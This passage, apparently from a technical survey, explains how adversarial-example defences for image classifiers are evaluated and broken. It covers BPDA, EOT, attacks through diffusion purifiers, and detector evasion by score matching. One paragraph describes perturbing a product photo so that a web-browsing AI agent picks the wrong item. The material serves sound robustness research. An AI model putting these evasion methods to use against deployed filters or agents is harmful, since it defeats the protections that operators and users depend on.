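2. Run the real classifier on z and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to z.
3. Multiply this gradient by J_q(x)^T, as if z had come from q.
4. Move x in the resulting direction and clip it to the norm ball, as in ordinary PGD.

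A preprocessor that removes noise should return nearly the same picture it received, so the simplest stand-in is the identity function, q(x) = x. Multiplying by its matrix changes nothing, so the attacker can skip that step. In the rounding example, suppose the loss rises as z increases from 96. The attack then raises the pixel from 100 to 102, 104 and 106, and at 106 the preprocessor's output jumps to 112.

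BPDA has to keep the real preprocessor in the forward pass. If the attacker used the identity function in both passes, the attack would target only the bare classifier, which is the oblivious attack. Athalye and colleagues found that replacing the preprocessor in both passes was completely ineffective against one defence and many times less effective against another. BPDA's gradients are slightly wrong, so it often needs more steps than an attack with exact gradients.

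Randomness calls for a different remedy. If the preprocessor makes a random choice r each time it runs, a perturbation that works for one choice may fail for the next. The attacker should therefore raise the average loss over all choices. Expectation over transformation, or EOT, does this by averaging gradients:

```
∇_x E_r[ L( f(p_r(x)), y ) ]  =  E_r[ ∇_x L( f(p_r(x)), y ) ]
                              ≈  (1/n) · Σ_j ∇_x L( f(p_{r_j}(x)), y )
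```

Here p_r is the preprocessor with random choice r, and r_1 to r_n are fresh draws at every step. If the gradient for some pixel is +1 on 60% of draws and −1 on the other 40%, a single draw gives the right direction 60% of the time, but the average of 41 draws gives it about 90% of the time. If a preprocessor is random and non-differentiable, the attacker can compute each gradient in the sum with BPDA.

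### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye and colleagues applied these techniques to the nine defences presented at ICLR 2018 as robust to white-box attacks but without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on gradient masking. The attacks defeated six of those seven completely and the other partially, each within the threat model its developers had chosen.

Five of the seven changed the input before classifying it. These are the results for four of them, without adversarial training:

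| Preprocessing | Dataset | Accuracy in the developers' tests | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encode each colour value as a row of ones and zeros | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Drop pixels and fill them in, or rebuild the picture from clean patches | ImageNet | Over 60% | 0% |
| Resize and pad at random | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| Move the picture towards likelier ones with a generative model (PixelDefend) | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

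The developers of random resizing had tried an adaptive attack that averaged over a small fixed set of resizing patterns, but its perturbations overfitted to those patterns. The developers had dismissed a search over more patterns as "computationally impossible", but EOT needs only a sample of them at each step. PixelDefend's developers had likewise ruled out an end-to-end attack because they expected vanishing gradients and heavy computation. With BPDA, the attacker can skip the long calculation on the backward pass.

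Defense-GAN, which replaces a picture with the closest one that a generative model can produce, partially withstood attack. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the pictures the model could produce, so even a perfect version of the defence would not have stopped them. The real version searched for the closest picture imperfectly, which disrupted the attack, and it kept 55% accuracy on MNIST.

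The two defences that did not rely on masking both used forms of adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce either below its claimed accuracy. Adding a preprocessor to adversarial training could make a model less robust. The encoding defence in the table's first row, combined with adversarial training, reached 80% accuracy in its developers' tests but 30% under BPDA, while adversarial training alone kept 47%. Athalye and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to the weak attack used to generate the training examples.

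The developers' own results for that combination had already contained a sign of trouble. Adversarial examples transferred from another model lowered its accuracy to 67%, while a white-box attack lowered it only to 80%. An attacker with full access can also use transferred examples, so a white-box attack should lower accuracy at least as much.

### Mixup Inference

By the following year, developers were citing these techniques and including adaptive attacks in their evaluations, but some of those attacks still did not properly account for the preprocessing.

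Pang, Xu and Zhu (2019), in *Mixup Inference*, blended each input with other pictures before classifying it:

```
x̃_k = λ·x + (1 − λ)·s_k
```

Here s_k is a randomly chosen clean picture and λ is the input's share of the blend. The system averages the classifier's predictions over several blends. With λ = 0.6, a perturbation of 8/255 shrinks to 4.8/255. The rest of the input shrinks by the same factor, so Pang and colleagues used classifiers trained with blended pictures. They also expected the random choice of clean pictures to make an adaptive attack harder.

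Tramèr and colleagues re-evaluated the strongest version on CIFAR-10, which added the blending to an adversarially trained model. The model's robust accuracy was 42.5% without blending, and with blending it was 63.4% under an oblivious attack and roughly 57% under the developers' adaptive attack. The evaluators found it suspicious that the last two figures were so close, since an attack that takes account of the defence should almost always do much better than one that ignores it.

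The source code explained the small gap. An appendix to the original paper describes an attack that averages gradients over several blends at every step, but the code ran PGD to completion several times and averaged the finished perturbations. If two runs push a pixel in opposite directions, their changes cancel, and the average may not fool the classifier on any blend. Tramèr and colleagues calculated gradients through the whole blending step, choosing new pictures each time, and accuracy fell to 43.9%.

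The blending had appeared to add about 21 percentage points, but only 1.4 of those remained. In the developers' own tests, it also lowered accuracy on unattacked pictures from 89.7% to 84.2%. Blending is a weighted sum with an exact gradient, so the attack needed neither BPDA nor any EOT beyond the averaging already built into the defence. Tramèr and colleagues stopped after 50 PGD steps because the attack took so much computation, and thought more steps would probably lower the figure further.

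### ME-Net and what was left of it

In *ME-Net*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) deleted random pixels from each picture and rebuilt it with matrix estimation, a family of methods for filling in missing entries of a table. These methods work when the table has a simple overall structure, as most photographs do. The researchers hoped that deletion would destroy the perturbation's fine structure and reconstruction would restore the object. They also trained the classifier on reconstructed pictures, using several random masks (patterns of deleted pixels) for each original picture.

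The evaluation of ME-Net was much more thorough than the partial tests of 2018. After 1,000 steps of BPDA, its measured accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 40.8% without adversarial training and 52.8% with it, compared with 45.0% for adversarial training alone. The evaluation also included two attacks designed specifically for ME-Net, but neither reduced accuracy as far as plain BPDA did, which shows that an attack designed for a particular defence can still be a poor test of it.

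What the evaluation lacked was averaging over the masks. The developers had restarted the attack several times, but each step still followed the gradient for a single random mask. Tramèr and colleagues first reproduced the BPDA attack on a version of ME-Net with a faster reconstruction method, then averaged the gradient over 40 masks at every step:

| Version of ME-Net | BPDA alone | BPDA with EOT |
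|---|---|---|
| Without adversarial training | 35% | 15% |
| With adversarial training | 50% | 32% |

The combined defence did worse than adversarial training alone, which gives the same network more than 40% accuracy under attack. This is probably because the developers generated the training examples with BPDA alone, which was too weak to find the worst cases. The encoding defence had the same problem in 2018.

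A network with ordinary training and no defence usually falls to about 0% accuracy, so the remaining 15% needs explaining. To find out where this robustness came from, Tramèr and colleagues removed the preprocessor and attacked the classifier alone, but could not get its accuracy below 10%. Training on masked and rebuilt pictures had apparently made the classifier a little more robust, which supports part of the developers' reasoning. Most of the remaining robustness seems to come from that training, and little from cleaning pictures at test time. Tramèr and colleagues leave open whether a stronger attack could remove even this.

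Evaluating a defence fairly therefore requires attacking its parts separately after the whole has failed. Simply calling this defence "broken" would have hidden a small real effect, which the original figure of 40.8% exaggerated.

The scoring rule also affects how robust a randomised defence appears. ME-Net draws one mask per input, and an unlucky mask can cause an error even on an unattacked picture. If an evaluator counts every such error as a successful attack, the defence looks weaker than it is. *Stochastic Security* (2020) proposes judging a random preprocessor T by its average prediction, F(x) = E[f(T(x))], with enough draws to estimate it accurately. This is the right measure if the deployed system averages many draws. If it uses one, an attacker who can resubmit a picture may need only one bad draw. A picture that fails on 20% of draws will fail at least once in ten attempts 89%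 of the time. Some results hold under either rule. Accuracy with random resizing fell to 0% even though Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only when all ten draws gave a wrong answer.

### What later work kept

BPDA and EOT became standard tools, but later researchers found that a careless use of either could also overstate robustness. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, rebuilt a defence called BaRT, which applies a random sequence of operations such as cropping, blurring and compression. Its developers had trained small neural networks as stand-ins for these operations. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, accuracy depended heavily on how the attacker obtained the gradients:

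| Source of the gradients | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No attack | 88.1% |
| Trained stand-ins for most operations | 52.3% |
| Identity function for every operation | 36.5% |
| Exact gradients where they exist, trained stand-ins elsewhere | 25.2% |

The elaborate stand-in networks did worse than using no stand-in network, partly because each output pixel could depend only on input pixels fewer than 11 places away, whereas cropping can move content much further across a 224-pixel picture. It is best to use BPDA only for steps that have no gradient of their own.

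EOT attacks can also overstate robustness. Sitawarin and colleagues built a random-transformation defence from differentiable operations only and tuned it to be as robust as possible. A standard EOT attack left it with 70.8% accuracy. When they also changed the attack's loss and optimiser, accuracy fell to 6.3%. Averaging over the random transformations gives a better estimate of the gradient, but the attack can still fail if its optimiser or loss is poorly chosen.

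Evaluations from 2026 use the same methods. *PurSAMERE* (2026), which describes another method for cleaning images, reports both an attack on the classifier alone and a BPDA attack by an opponent who knows the whole cleaning process. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models* (2026), a study of audio deepfake detection, uses BPDA and EOT on a defence that first decides whether a recording needs cleaning, and includes that decision in the attack.

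Simple preprocessing has also returned as a defence, now for AI agents that read web pages as images. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) showed an agent a shop page with five products and asked it to pick a particular one. The attacker altered the photo of a wrong product to make the agent choose it. When the attacker knew the agent's model but not the defence, accuracy was 40.0% with JPEG compression and 39.6% with added noise. When the attack ran through the defence, using BPDA for the compression and averaging over the noise, accuracy fell to 8.3% and 12.1%. The test covered only 60 pages, so the exact figures are uncertain, but both drops are large. Diffusion-based purifiers, which clean a picture with an image-generating model, kept more of their accuracy but are harder to attack thoroughly.

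## Defences too costly to attack in full

Some defences do so much computation on each input that it is hard to calculate a gradient through them. Diffusion-based purification is the main example. Evaluators therefore approximate the gradient, and if the attack then fails, the cause may be the approximation rather than the defence.

### Adding noise and removing it

A diffusion model learns to turn noise into pictures by removing a little noise at a time. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, used one as a preprocessor, which they called DiffPure. It first adds noise to the incoming picture x:

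```
x_noisy = sqrt(a) · x + sqrt(1 − a) · ε
```

Here ε is random noise, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the picture survives. The diffusion model then removes the noise over many small steps, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. As with simpler preprocessors, the noise should drown out the perturbation but leave enough of the object for the model to restore. Nie and colleagues proved that adding more noise brings the distributions of clean and attacked pictures closer together. But too much noise destroys the object, so they had to choose an intermediate amount.

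DiffPure needs no training on any particular attack. It kept 70.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack with perturbations limited to 8/255, and Nie and colleagues reported gains of up to 5.44 percentage points over the best adversarial training. Developers of earlier purifiers had mostly tested them with black-box attacks or approximate gradients. Nie and colleagues wanted a stricter test that used gradients through the whole defence.

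### Three ways around the memory limit

To calculate a gradient, software normally runs the system forwards, stores every layer's intermediate results, and then applies the chain rule backwards. A purifier runs a large network once per denoising step, so memory use grows in proportion to the number of steps. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) gives the example of a 2 GB diffusion model that needs up to 25 GB after five steps.

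Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method to compute gradients without storing the intermediate pictures. They treated denoising as a continuous process, described by a differential equation with a random term. A second equation describes how the gradient changes along the same path. A numerical solver starts from the cleaned picture and runs both equations backwards, reconstructing the intermediate pictures as it goes. Memory use stays constant, but the reconstruction is accurate only if the solver's error is small.

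A solver that runs backwards in coarse steps can calculate the gradient at pictures the defence never produced. Suppose each step of a process reduces a value by 10%, so 1 becomes 0.9. A simple solver running backwards adds 10% of 0.9 and arrives at 0.99. After ten steps forwards and ten back, it arrives at about 0.90 instead of 1. With 100 steps of 1% in each direction, it would arrive at 0.99.

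Gradient checkpointing, a technique published in 2016, gives the exact gradient:

1. Run the purifier forwards, saving only the picture and the random noise at each step.
2. Rerun the last step from its saved picture, this time keeping the network's internal results.
3. Calculate the gradient through that one step, multiply it by the gradient from the later steps, and discard the internal results.
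4. Do the same for the step before, and continue back to the input.

In symbols, where x_t is the picture with t denoising steps still to go:

```
∂L/∂x_t = ∂L/∂x_{t−1} · ∂x_{t−1}/∂x_t
```

The saved pictures take up much less memory than the network's internal results. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026) measured memory use and running time on a similar defence that runs for 1,500 steps. Ordinary gradient calculation ran out of GPU memory after 150 steps. Checkpointing used a constant amount of memory and took about twice as long per step.

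A third option is to attack a shorter version of the defence. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) removed the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, so that the ordinary gradient calculation fitted in memory. They used this "surrogate process" only to find adversarial examples, which they then tested on the original defence.

### DiffPure's accuracy from 2022 to 2026

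Lee and Kim found that the same PGD attack left DiffPure with 74.38% accuracy when the gradients came from the adjoint method and 46.84% when they came from the surrogate process. The choice of attack also mattered, since AutoAttack left 63.60%. For a related purifier called GDMP, accuracy fell from 75.59% under BPDA to 24.06%. BPDA skips the purifier on the backward pass, which seems to be a poor approximation when the purifier changes the image so much.

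*ADBM* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2024) used checkpointing to attack DiffPure with exact gradients, averaging them over 20 random draws at each of 200 PGD steps. The attack reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 45.83%, and doubling either the draws or the steps made no real difference. An earlier attack with exact gradients had reduced it only to 53.52%, which Li and colleagues attribute to too few steps or draws.

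Checkpointing code can also be wrong. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) report problems in every earlier implementation they examined. For example, rounding could make the backward pass rerun a denoising step at a slightly different time from the forward pass. With corrected code, they reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 48.05% in only ten attack steps, compared with 62.11% in an earlier study.

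The consequences were worse for MimicDiffusion, a purifier that generates a new picture from pure noise and uses the input only to guide the process. The guidance is a gradient, so an attacker needs the gradient of a gradient, which standard software does not calculate by default. Its developers had reported about 92% robust accuracy. When Kassis and colleagues included the missing calculation, accuracy fell to between 25% and 28%, even with a majority vote over 128 purified copies.

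Du and colleagues checked their gradients against directly calculated ones before attacking and found differences of about a millionth or less. The table gives results from all five evaluations on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255.

| Evaluation | Gradients | Attack | Images | DiffPure's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, 2022 | Adjoint | AutoAttack | 512 | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim, 2023 | Surrogate | PGD, 200 steps | 512 | 46.84% |
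| Li and colleagues, 2024 | Exact | PGD, 200 steps | 512 | 45.83% |
| Kassis and colleagues, 2024 | Exact | AutoAttack, 10 steps | 256 | 48.05% |
| Du and colleagues, 2026 | Exact | PGD, 100 steps | 510 | 43.53% |

The last four figures agree well, given that the studies used different images and sometimes different classifiers. With about 500 images, sampling error alone is roughly 4 percentage points either way. On ImageNet, with a limit of 4/255, Du and colleagues tested two classifiers on only 100 images and measured 22% and 34%, where Nie and colleagues had reported 40.93% and 44.39%.

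Du and colleagues also attacked the 1,500-step defence from *Stochastic Security*, which uses an energy-based model instead of a diffusion model. *Stochastic Security* had reported 54.9% accuracy under BPDA and EOT. Du and colleagues retrained the defence with a smoother network, and an exact-gradient attack reduced its accuracy to 6.08%. BPDA and EOT reduced the retrained version's accuracy only to 49.8%, so most of the drop comes from using exact gradients rather than from the retraining.

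An accuracy of about 45% is still far higher than an undefended classifier's, but it puts purification behind adversarial training, reversing the original ranking. In Li and colleagues' comparison, the best adversarially trained model kept 70.72% accuracy under the ℓ∞ limit, while a faster version of DiffPure kept 42.2%. Purification did better against changes that the training had not covered. When the limit was on the overall size of the change (the ℓ2 norm), DiffPure kept 60.8% and the adversarially trained model 28.98%. The exact gaps are uncertain because Li and colleagues used different attacks on the two kinds of defence and were developing their own purifier.

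Evaluators of new purifiers still differ in how they obtain gradients. *NADD* (2026) evaluates its new purifier with the surrogate process and 20 random draws. In the shopping-agent tests described earlier, Lin and colleagues used exact gradients for their diffusion purifiers. When they ran the attack for longer on 20 of the pages, one purifier lost another 15 points of accuracy, with an uncertainty range of 2.5 to 30. An attack that uses exact gradients can therefore still be too short.

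### Scoring a defence that changes its answer

Like ME-Net, DiffPure can label the same image differently on different runs. Du and colleagues ran three trials on the same 60 images. Accuracy ranged from 48% to 58% when they purified each image once, and from 55% to 58% when they averaged the classifier's output over 50 purified copies.

Kassis and colleagues think that testing only one purification of a picture overstates the defence's robustness, because an attacker can often resubmit the picture. They purified ten copies at every attack step and counted the attack as successful if the classifier got any copy wrong. DiffPure's accuracy was 17.19% under this criterion and 39.45% when the classifier had to get a majority of the copies wrong.

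Under the first of these rules, the attack gets many chances, since it may run for 100 steps with ten new copies at each. Du and colleagues warn that stopping at the first lucky draw can overstate an attack's success. *DiffAttack* (2023), which introduced another memory-saving attack, had reported 46.88% accuracy for DiffPure. When Du and colleagues ran its code and scored the adversarial examples on 50 fresh copies each, accuracy was 61.57%. Errors in evaluation can therefore make a randomised defence look weaker as well as stronger. The 17.19% is relevant to a spam filter that lets senders retry indefinitely, but much less relevant to a system that sees each picture once.

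Researchers also disagree about whether averaging gradients over random draws is a good way to attack purifiers. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, argue that the average can mislead the attack, so their attack concentrates on the purified copies that are easiest to attack. Kassis and colleagues repeated both approaches with corrected gradients. Under majority voting on DiffPure, the selective attack beat averaging by only three images out of 256, and it did clearly worse on GDMP. This suggests that faulty gradients explain much of the selective attack's earlier advantage.

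### What purification contributes

Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, found that DiffPure moves attacked pictures further from the clean originals, contrary to the usual explanation that it moves them closer. On CIFAR-10, the average ℓ2 distance from the clean picture was 1.08 before purification and 3.64 after it. Most of this movement came from the purifier's random noise.

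Liu and Wei then fixed the random noise and compared the outputs for slightly different versions of one picture. The versions were about 1.0 from their centre before purification and about 0.24 afterwards. Purification therefore shrinks the differences between similar inputs, including the difference an attacker introduces. They regard this compression as the real source of robustness and attribute the rest to randomness, which makes good attack directions hard to find even with EOT.

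They cite an earlier evaluation in which DiffPure's accuracy fell to 16.8% once the attacker knew the random draws. A real attacker would not normally know them, and the principles in the first section allow a defence to keep fresh random numbers secret. The 16.8% therefore measures how much DiffPure depends on randomness, and does not replace the 45%.

It is unclear how much of the 45% a better attack could remove. There may be no permitted change that fools the classifier on most random draws, or current attacks may fail to find one. Kassis and colleagues found such changes under a different threat model, which limits perceived difference instead of ℓ∞ distance. Their attack spread smooth changes over neighbouring pixels and reduced accuracy to 3.13% or less for every combination of purifier and classifier they tested, even with majority voting.

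### Nine defences that optimise at test time

Purifiers are among the defences that run an iterative procedure on each input, either to clean it or to adjust the model. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, re-evaluated nine of these defences on CIFAR-10. They also measured the robustness of the static model underneath each defence, which shows how much the extra computation adds.

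| What the defence does at test time | Running time | Claimed | Re-measured | Static model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves a differential equation in an added layer | 2× | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| Corrects the network's internal activations | 59× | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| Perturbs the input against all classes at once | 46× | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| Raises confidence in the current label | 8× | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
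| Makes altered views of the input agree | 518× | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| Takes one step towards inputs that look clean | 4× | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% |
| Takes several steps towards inputs that look clean | 40× | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
| Compares the input with other images | 407× | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| Removes added noise from ten copies | 176× | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% |

The second row uses a limit of 2/255, and all the other rows use 8/255. Croce and colleagues got the 34.5% in the second row when they reproduced a test for which the developers had reported 50%.

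Five of the nine defences had a robust static model; one matched it and four did slightly worse. The other four defences added some robustness to models that had almost none, but only the last kept more than 13%. Lee and Kim later attacked that defence with different settings and measured 33.48%, almost the same as the 33.7% in the table.

Long computation times had discouraged developers from attacking several defences properly. The second defence's developers argued that its gradients were too difficult to calculate, but Croce and colleagues approximated them with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The last defence's developers had used BPDA even though every operation was differentiable. Other developers had attacked the static model and transferred the results to the full defence. Some of them used AutoAttack, which by default returns the original image when it fails,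 so most of their "adversarial" inputs were clean.

The fourth defence could not have worked even in principle. It changes each input to make the classifier more confident in the label it already gives, so the label stays the same. The higher confidence makes gradients less useful to an attacker, which accounts for the claimed improvement. Under an attack that used only the predicted labels, accuracy was 66.6% with and without the defence.

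The developers of the first defence also overestimated its robustness because they used the adjoint method. Lee and Kim measured 57.76% accuracy with the adjoint method and 49.28% with exact gradients, which gave a stronger attack. The static model alone scored 53.69%, so the defence actually reduced accuracy by about 4 points, though it had appeared to improve it by about the same amount.

### When cost protects the defender

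Attackers have limited resources, so a defence that takes a lot of computation to attack might offer some protection even if it would eventually fail. Croce and colleagues suggest that heavy computation could become a strength if it burdens the attacker even more than the defender. DiffPure does require much more computation from the attacker. Li and colleagues calculate that their attack calls the denoising network 400,000 times for each image (100 denoising steps × 20 random draws × 200 attack steps), while the defender needs only 100 calls to classify it.

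But the defender has to purify every input, while the attacker only has to process the pictures they attack. The 400,000 calls equal 4,000 ordinary purifications, so a service that purifies a million pictures a day makes 250 times as many calls daily as an attacker needs for one adversarial example, not counting the attacker's backward passes. Doubling the number of denoising steps would double the computation for both sides. In cryptography, by contrast, adding one bit to a key doubles the work of guessing it but adds almost no work for the user. Randomness is a better way to make more work for the attacker, who has to average over 20 draws while the defender uses one.

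The attacker may also find a method that needs less computation. *Keep It Real* (2025) reports spending about 2,000 GPU-hours on an attack that trained a separate network to imitate a diffusion purifier. A second attack used exact gradients on a weaker purifier with nine steps. It took 96 GPU-hours (two GPUs for two days) and reduced accuracy to an estimated 14.1% on 64 pictures that the defence had classified correctly. Much of the computation an attack uses can therefore come from choosing a poor method. Checkpointing and the surrogate process also made attacks on DiffPure more practical without any change to the defence.

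Heavy computation protects a defence when no easier attack is known and each success is worth less to the attacker than the computation it takes. A spammer who needs a new adversarial picture for every message may give up, but someone who needs to get only one file past a scanner may not. Purification may also help against attackers who can only send queries. Li and colleagues ran three query-based attacks and one transfer attack on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs. DiffPure kept 92.20% accuracy on average, compared with 81.38% for the best adversarially trained model. However, the transfer attack did not take the defence into account and the query attacks were general-purpose methods, so a determined attacker might do better.

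A developer who relies on attacks needing too much computation should state the attacker's computing budget in the threat model, and check that the most computation-heavy part of the defence is useful. Much of DiffPure's computation was not. Li and colleagues tested a version that adds no new randomness while denoising, and its robust accuracy was 41.21% with 100 steps and 41.41% with one. The extra 99 steps raised accuracy on unattacked images by less than two percentage points. The researchers estimate that a thorough attack on the purifier with five steps takes about as much computation as running AutoAttack.

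## Detectors tested apart from the classifier they protect

A detector only has to flag an attacked picture as suspicious so that the system can reject it, whereas preprocessors and purifiers are meant to give the right answer for it. Detection looks easier, and many developers turned to it in 2016 and 2017, after most attempts to classify adversarial examples correctly had failed. The filters now placed around language models work on the same principle.

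A typical detector calculates one or more suspicion scores and rejects the input if any score is above its threshold. The attacker therefore needs a single input that fools the classifier and keeps every score at or below its threshold.

Developers have often tested less than this. Some generated adversarial examples for the classifier alone and counted how many the detector caught, as in the earlier example with 100 images. Others examined the rejection rules one at a time, found that attacks which passed one rule tended to fail another, and concluded that the rules were hard to satisfy together. That conclusion depends on how well the attacks searched for an input that passes every rule.

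### Ten detectors and three kinds of attacker

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, attacked ten detectors from seven recent papers. Some of the detectors were neural networks trained to recognise adversarial examples. Others used statistical tests, or checked whether the classifier's answer survived blurring or random changes. Carlini and Wagner tested them against attackers with three levels of knowledge:

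- A zero-knowledge attacker is the oblivious attacker of the earlier sections, who attacks only the classifier.
- A perfect-knowledge attacker knows the detector and its parameters, and attacks both parts together.
- A limited-knowledge attacker knows the type of detector and how the developers trained it, but has to train a copy on different data and hope that the attack transfers.

Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their developers had believed, even against the zero-knowledge attacker. The developers had mostly tested them against older, weaker attacks. One detector, a network that read the classifier's inner layers, caught 99% of the adversarial examples from two such attacks. When Carlini and Wagner used their own stronger attack, it caught 81% and wrongly rejected 28% of harmless pictures.

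None of the ten withstood the perfect-knowledge attacker. For several of them, Carlini and Wagner merged the classifier and the detector into a single classifier with one extra class, "adversarial", and ran their usual attack on it. They set the score of the extra class to

```
(detector score + 1) × (highest ordinary class score)
```

where a positive detector score means "reject". If the highest ordinary score is 10, a detector score of 0.2 gives the extra class 12, so "adversarial" wins. A detector score of −0.2 gives it 8, so the ordinary class wins. Any picture that the merged classifier puts in a wrong ordinary class has therefore also passed the detector.

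Their attack had no fixed size limit, so it almost always succeeded eventually. The more useful measure is how much further it had to move each picture when the detector was present, as an average ℓ2 distance:

| What the detector uses | Dataset | Caught by the detector (zero knowledge) | Change needed without the detector | Change needed with it (perfect knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An extra "adversarial" class in the classifier | MNIST | 98.5% | 2.05 | 2.26 |
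| A separate network that reads the picture | MNIST | 98% | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| A separate network that reads the classifier's inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 81% | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| Disagreement between randomised copies of the classifier | MNIST | 75% | 2.05 | 3.68 |
| Disagreement between randomised copies of the classifier | CIFAR-10 | 95% | about 0.2 | 1.1 |

The detectors with the best zero-knowledge results on MNIST added almost no protection against an attacker who knew about them. On CIFAR-10, no detector forced the attacker to make visible changes.

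Some detectors relied on quirks of the data. One used principal component analysis, which describes each picture as a mixture of patterns, ordered by how much they vary across the dataset. Adversarial examples on MNIST gave unusual weight to the last patterns. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the picture's border, which is black in nearly every MNIST digit but which ordinary attacks change slightly. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, and on MNIST an attacker could evade the detector by leaving those patterns unchanged. Another detector rejected pictures whose internal features were unlike those of the training data, but on CIFAR-10 the adversarial example looked more typical than the original picture 80% of the time.

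The detector in the table's last two rows used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, and rejected pictures whose predictions varied too much from run to run. Carlini and Wagner first attacked it using the merged classifier, but it still caught 60% of the adversarial examples. The optimiser could not balance the detector's score against the classifier's scores because they were on very different scales. Carlini and Wagner then searched for pictures that many randomised copies of the network would all put in the same wrong class, and succeeded 98% of the time. They still considered this detector the only one of the ten that was "not completely broken", because it forced the attacker to make much larger changes.

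Keeping the parameters secret helped little. A limited-knowledge attacker succeeded against the detector with an extra class 98% of the time, the same rate as against an undefended model, and needed changes only 4% larger.

### The Odds Are Odd

Carlini and Wagner thought randomness was the most promising direction for future defences. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, used it in a different way. They argued that adversarial examples are fragile, so that a little random noise tends to push the classifier's scores back towards the true class. Their detector adds noise to the input many times and measures how the scores change on average. Leaving out a normalising step, its statistic for each class i other than the predicted class c is

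```
T_i(x) = [ z_c(x) − z_i(x) ]  −  E_δ[ z_c(x + δ) − z_i(x + δ) ]
```

Here z_c and z_i are the classifier's raw scores for the two classes, δ is random noise, and E_δ is the average over that noise. T_i is the predicted class's lead over class i without noise, minus its average lead with noise. The detector rejects the input if T_i exceeds a threshold for any class i.

On CIFAR-10, Roth and colleagues' detector caught 99.1% of PGD examples and wrongly rejected 0.2% of clean pictures. They also tried an attacker who knew about the defence and averaged PGD's loss over 100 noisy copies of the picture at every step, as in expectation over transformation (EOT). The detection rate fell to 71.4%, at a false positive rate of 4.5%. They had also tried calculating gradients through the statistical test itself, but averaging produced a more effective attack.

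Tramèr and colleagues explained why these attacks failed by examining the two parts of the statistic separately. The statistic is large if the prediction is unusually confident without noise or is not robust to noise. Existing attacks produce at least one of these signs. PGD keeps raising the loss after the label has changed, so the classifier's predictions on its examples are far too confident. Attacks that look for the smallest possible change stop just across the decision boundary, where a little noise can reverse the prediction. Averaging PGD over noise makes the predictions more robust to noise but leaves them too confident.

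Some made-up numbers show the effect, with a rejection threshold of 2:

| Input | Lead without noise | Average lead with noise | Statistic | Rejected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary picture | 6 | 5 | 1 | No |
| PGD example | 30 | 18 | 12 | Yes |
| Smallest-change example | 0.1 | −4 | 4.1 | Yes |
| PGD averaged over noise | 30 | 26 | 4 | Yes |
| Example that copies an ordinary picture's scores | 6 | 5 | 1 | No |

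The last row describes the attack that worked. Tramèr and colleagues picked a real picture x_t from another class and searched for a permitted x' with the same scores:

```
minimise  ‖ z(x') − z(x_t) ‖²
```

If the target is a photograph of a dog, the attacker tries to reproduce that photograph's score for every class, including the moderate lead of "dog" over the other classes. This score matching always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17% of the examples. A version of the detector with ten sources of noise caught only 10%, because the extra checks needed looser thresholds to keep the false positive rate the same. The evaluators then averaged the matching objective over random noise, so that the scores would also behave normally when the detector added its own noise. The detection rate fell to 0%, below the rate at which the detector rejected real pictures.

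Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, independently developed a similar attack, which copied the average scores of a whole class instead of those of one picture. At a false positive rate of 5%, the attack cut the detection rate to 2.2% or less at every noise level they tested. They then tried to repair the detector by replacing the statistical test with a small neural network trained on examples from their own attack, which raised detection of that attack to 62.7%. When they added the new detector to the attacker's objective, detection fell to 1.7%. After 25 rounds of attack and retraining on the results, the detector caught 83.1% of the original score-matching examples but only 2.9% of those from a fresh attack on the final version.

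Hosseini and colleagues concluded that a classifier's scores cannot reliably reveal adversarial examples. Their experiments support this for ordinary networks, but adversarially trained classifiers may be different, since earlier research found it hard to make their scores match those of another class. Tramèr and colleagues expected score matching to be less effective against these classifiers but did not test this.

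### Turning a Weakness into a Strength

Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, designed a detector around a conflict between two rules. Its subtitle, *Turning a Weakness into a Strength*, refers to the fact that almost any natural picture has adversarial examples close by. The developers treated this as a sign that a picture is genuine. Their detector rejects an input in either of these cases:

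- Random noise changes the classifier's prediction too much.
- A gradient attack needs too many steps to change the input's label.

Natural images usually pass both rules. They pass the noise rule because random noise rarely hits the nearby adversarial examples, and the step rule because a directed search finds those examples quickly. An adversarial example just across the boundary fails the noise rule. Pushing it further across makes it more stable under noise, but may leave it too far from the boundary to pass the step rule.

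The developers attacked the whole detector with a loss made up of four terms, one to fool the classifier and three to satisfy the rules. These were the detection rates on ImageNet for one form of the attack, with thresholds set so that each detector wrongly rejected 20% of clean pictures:

| Attack's step size | Noise rule alone | Step rule alone | Full detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 58.5% | 20.5% | 49.4% |
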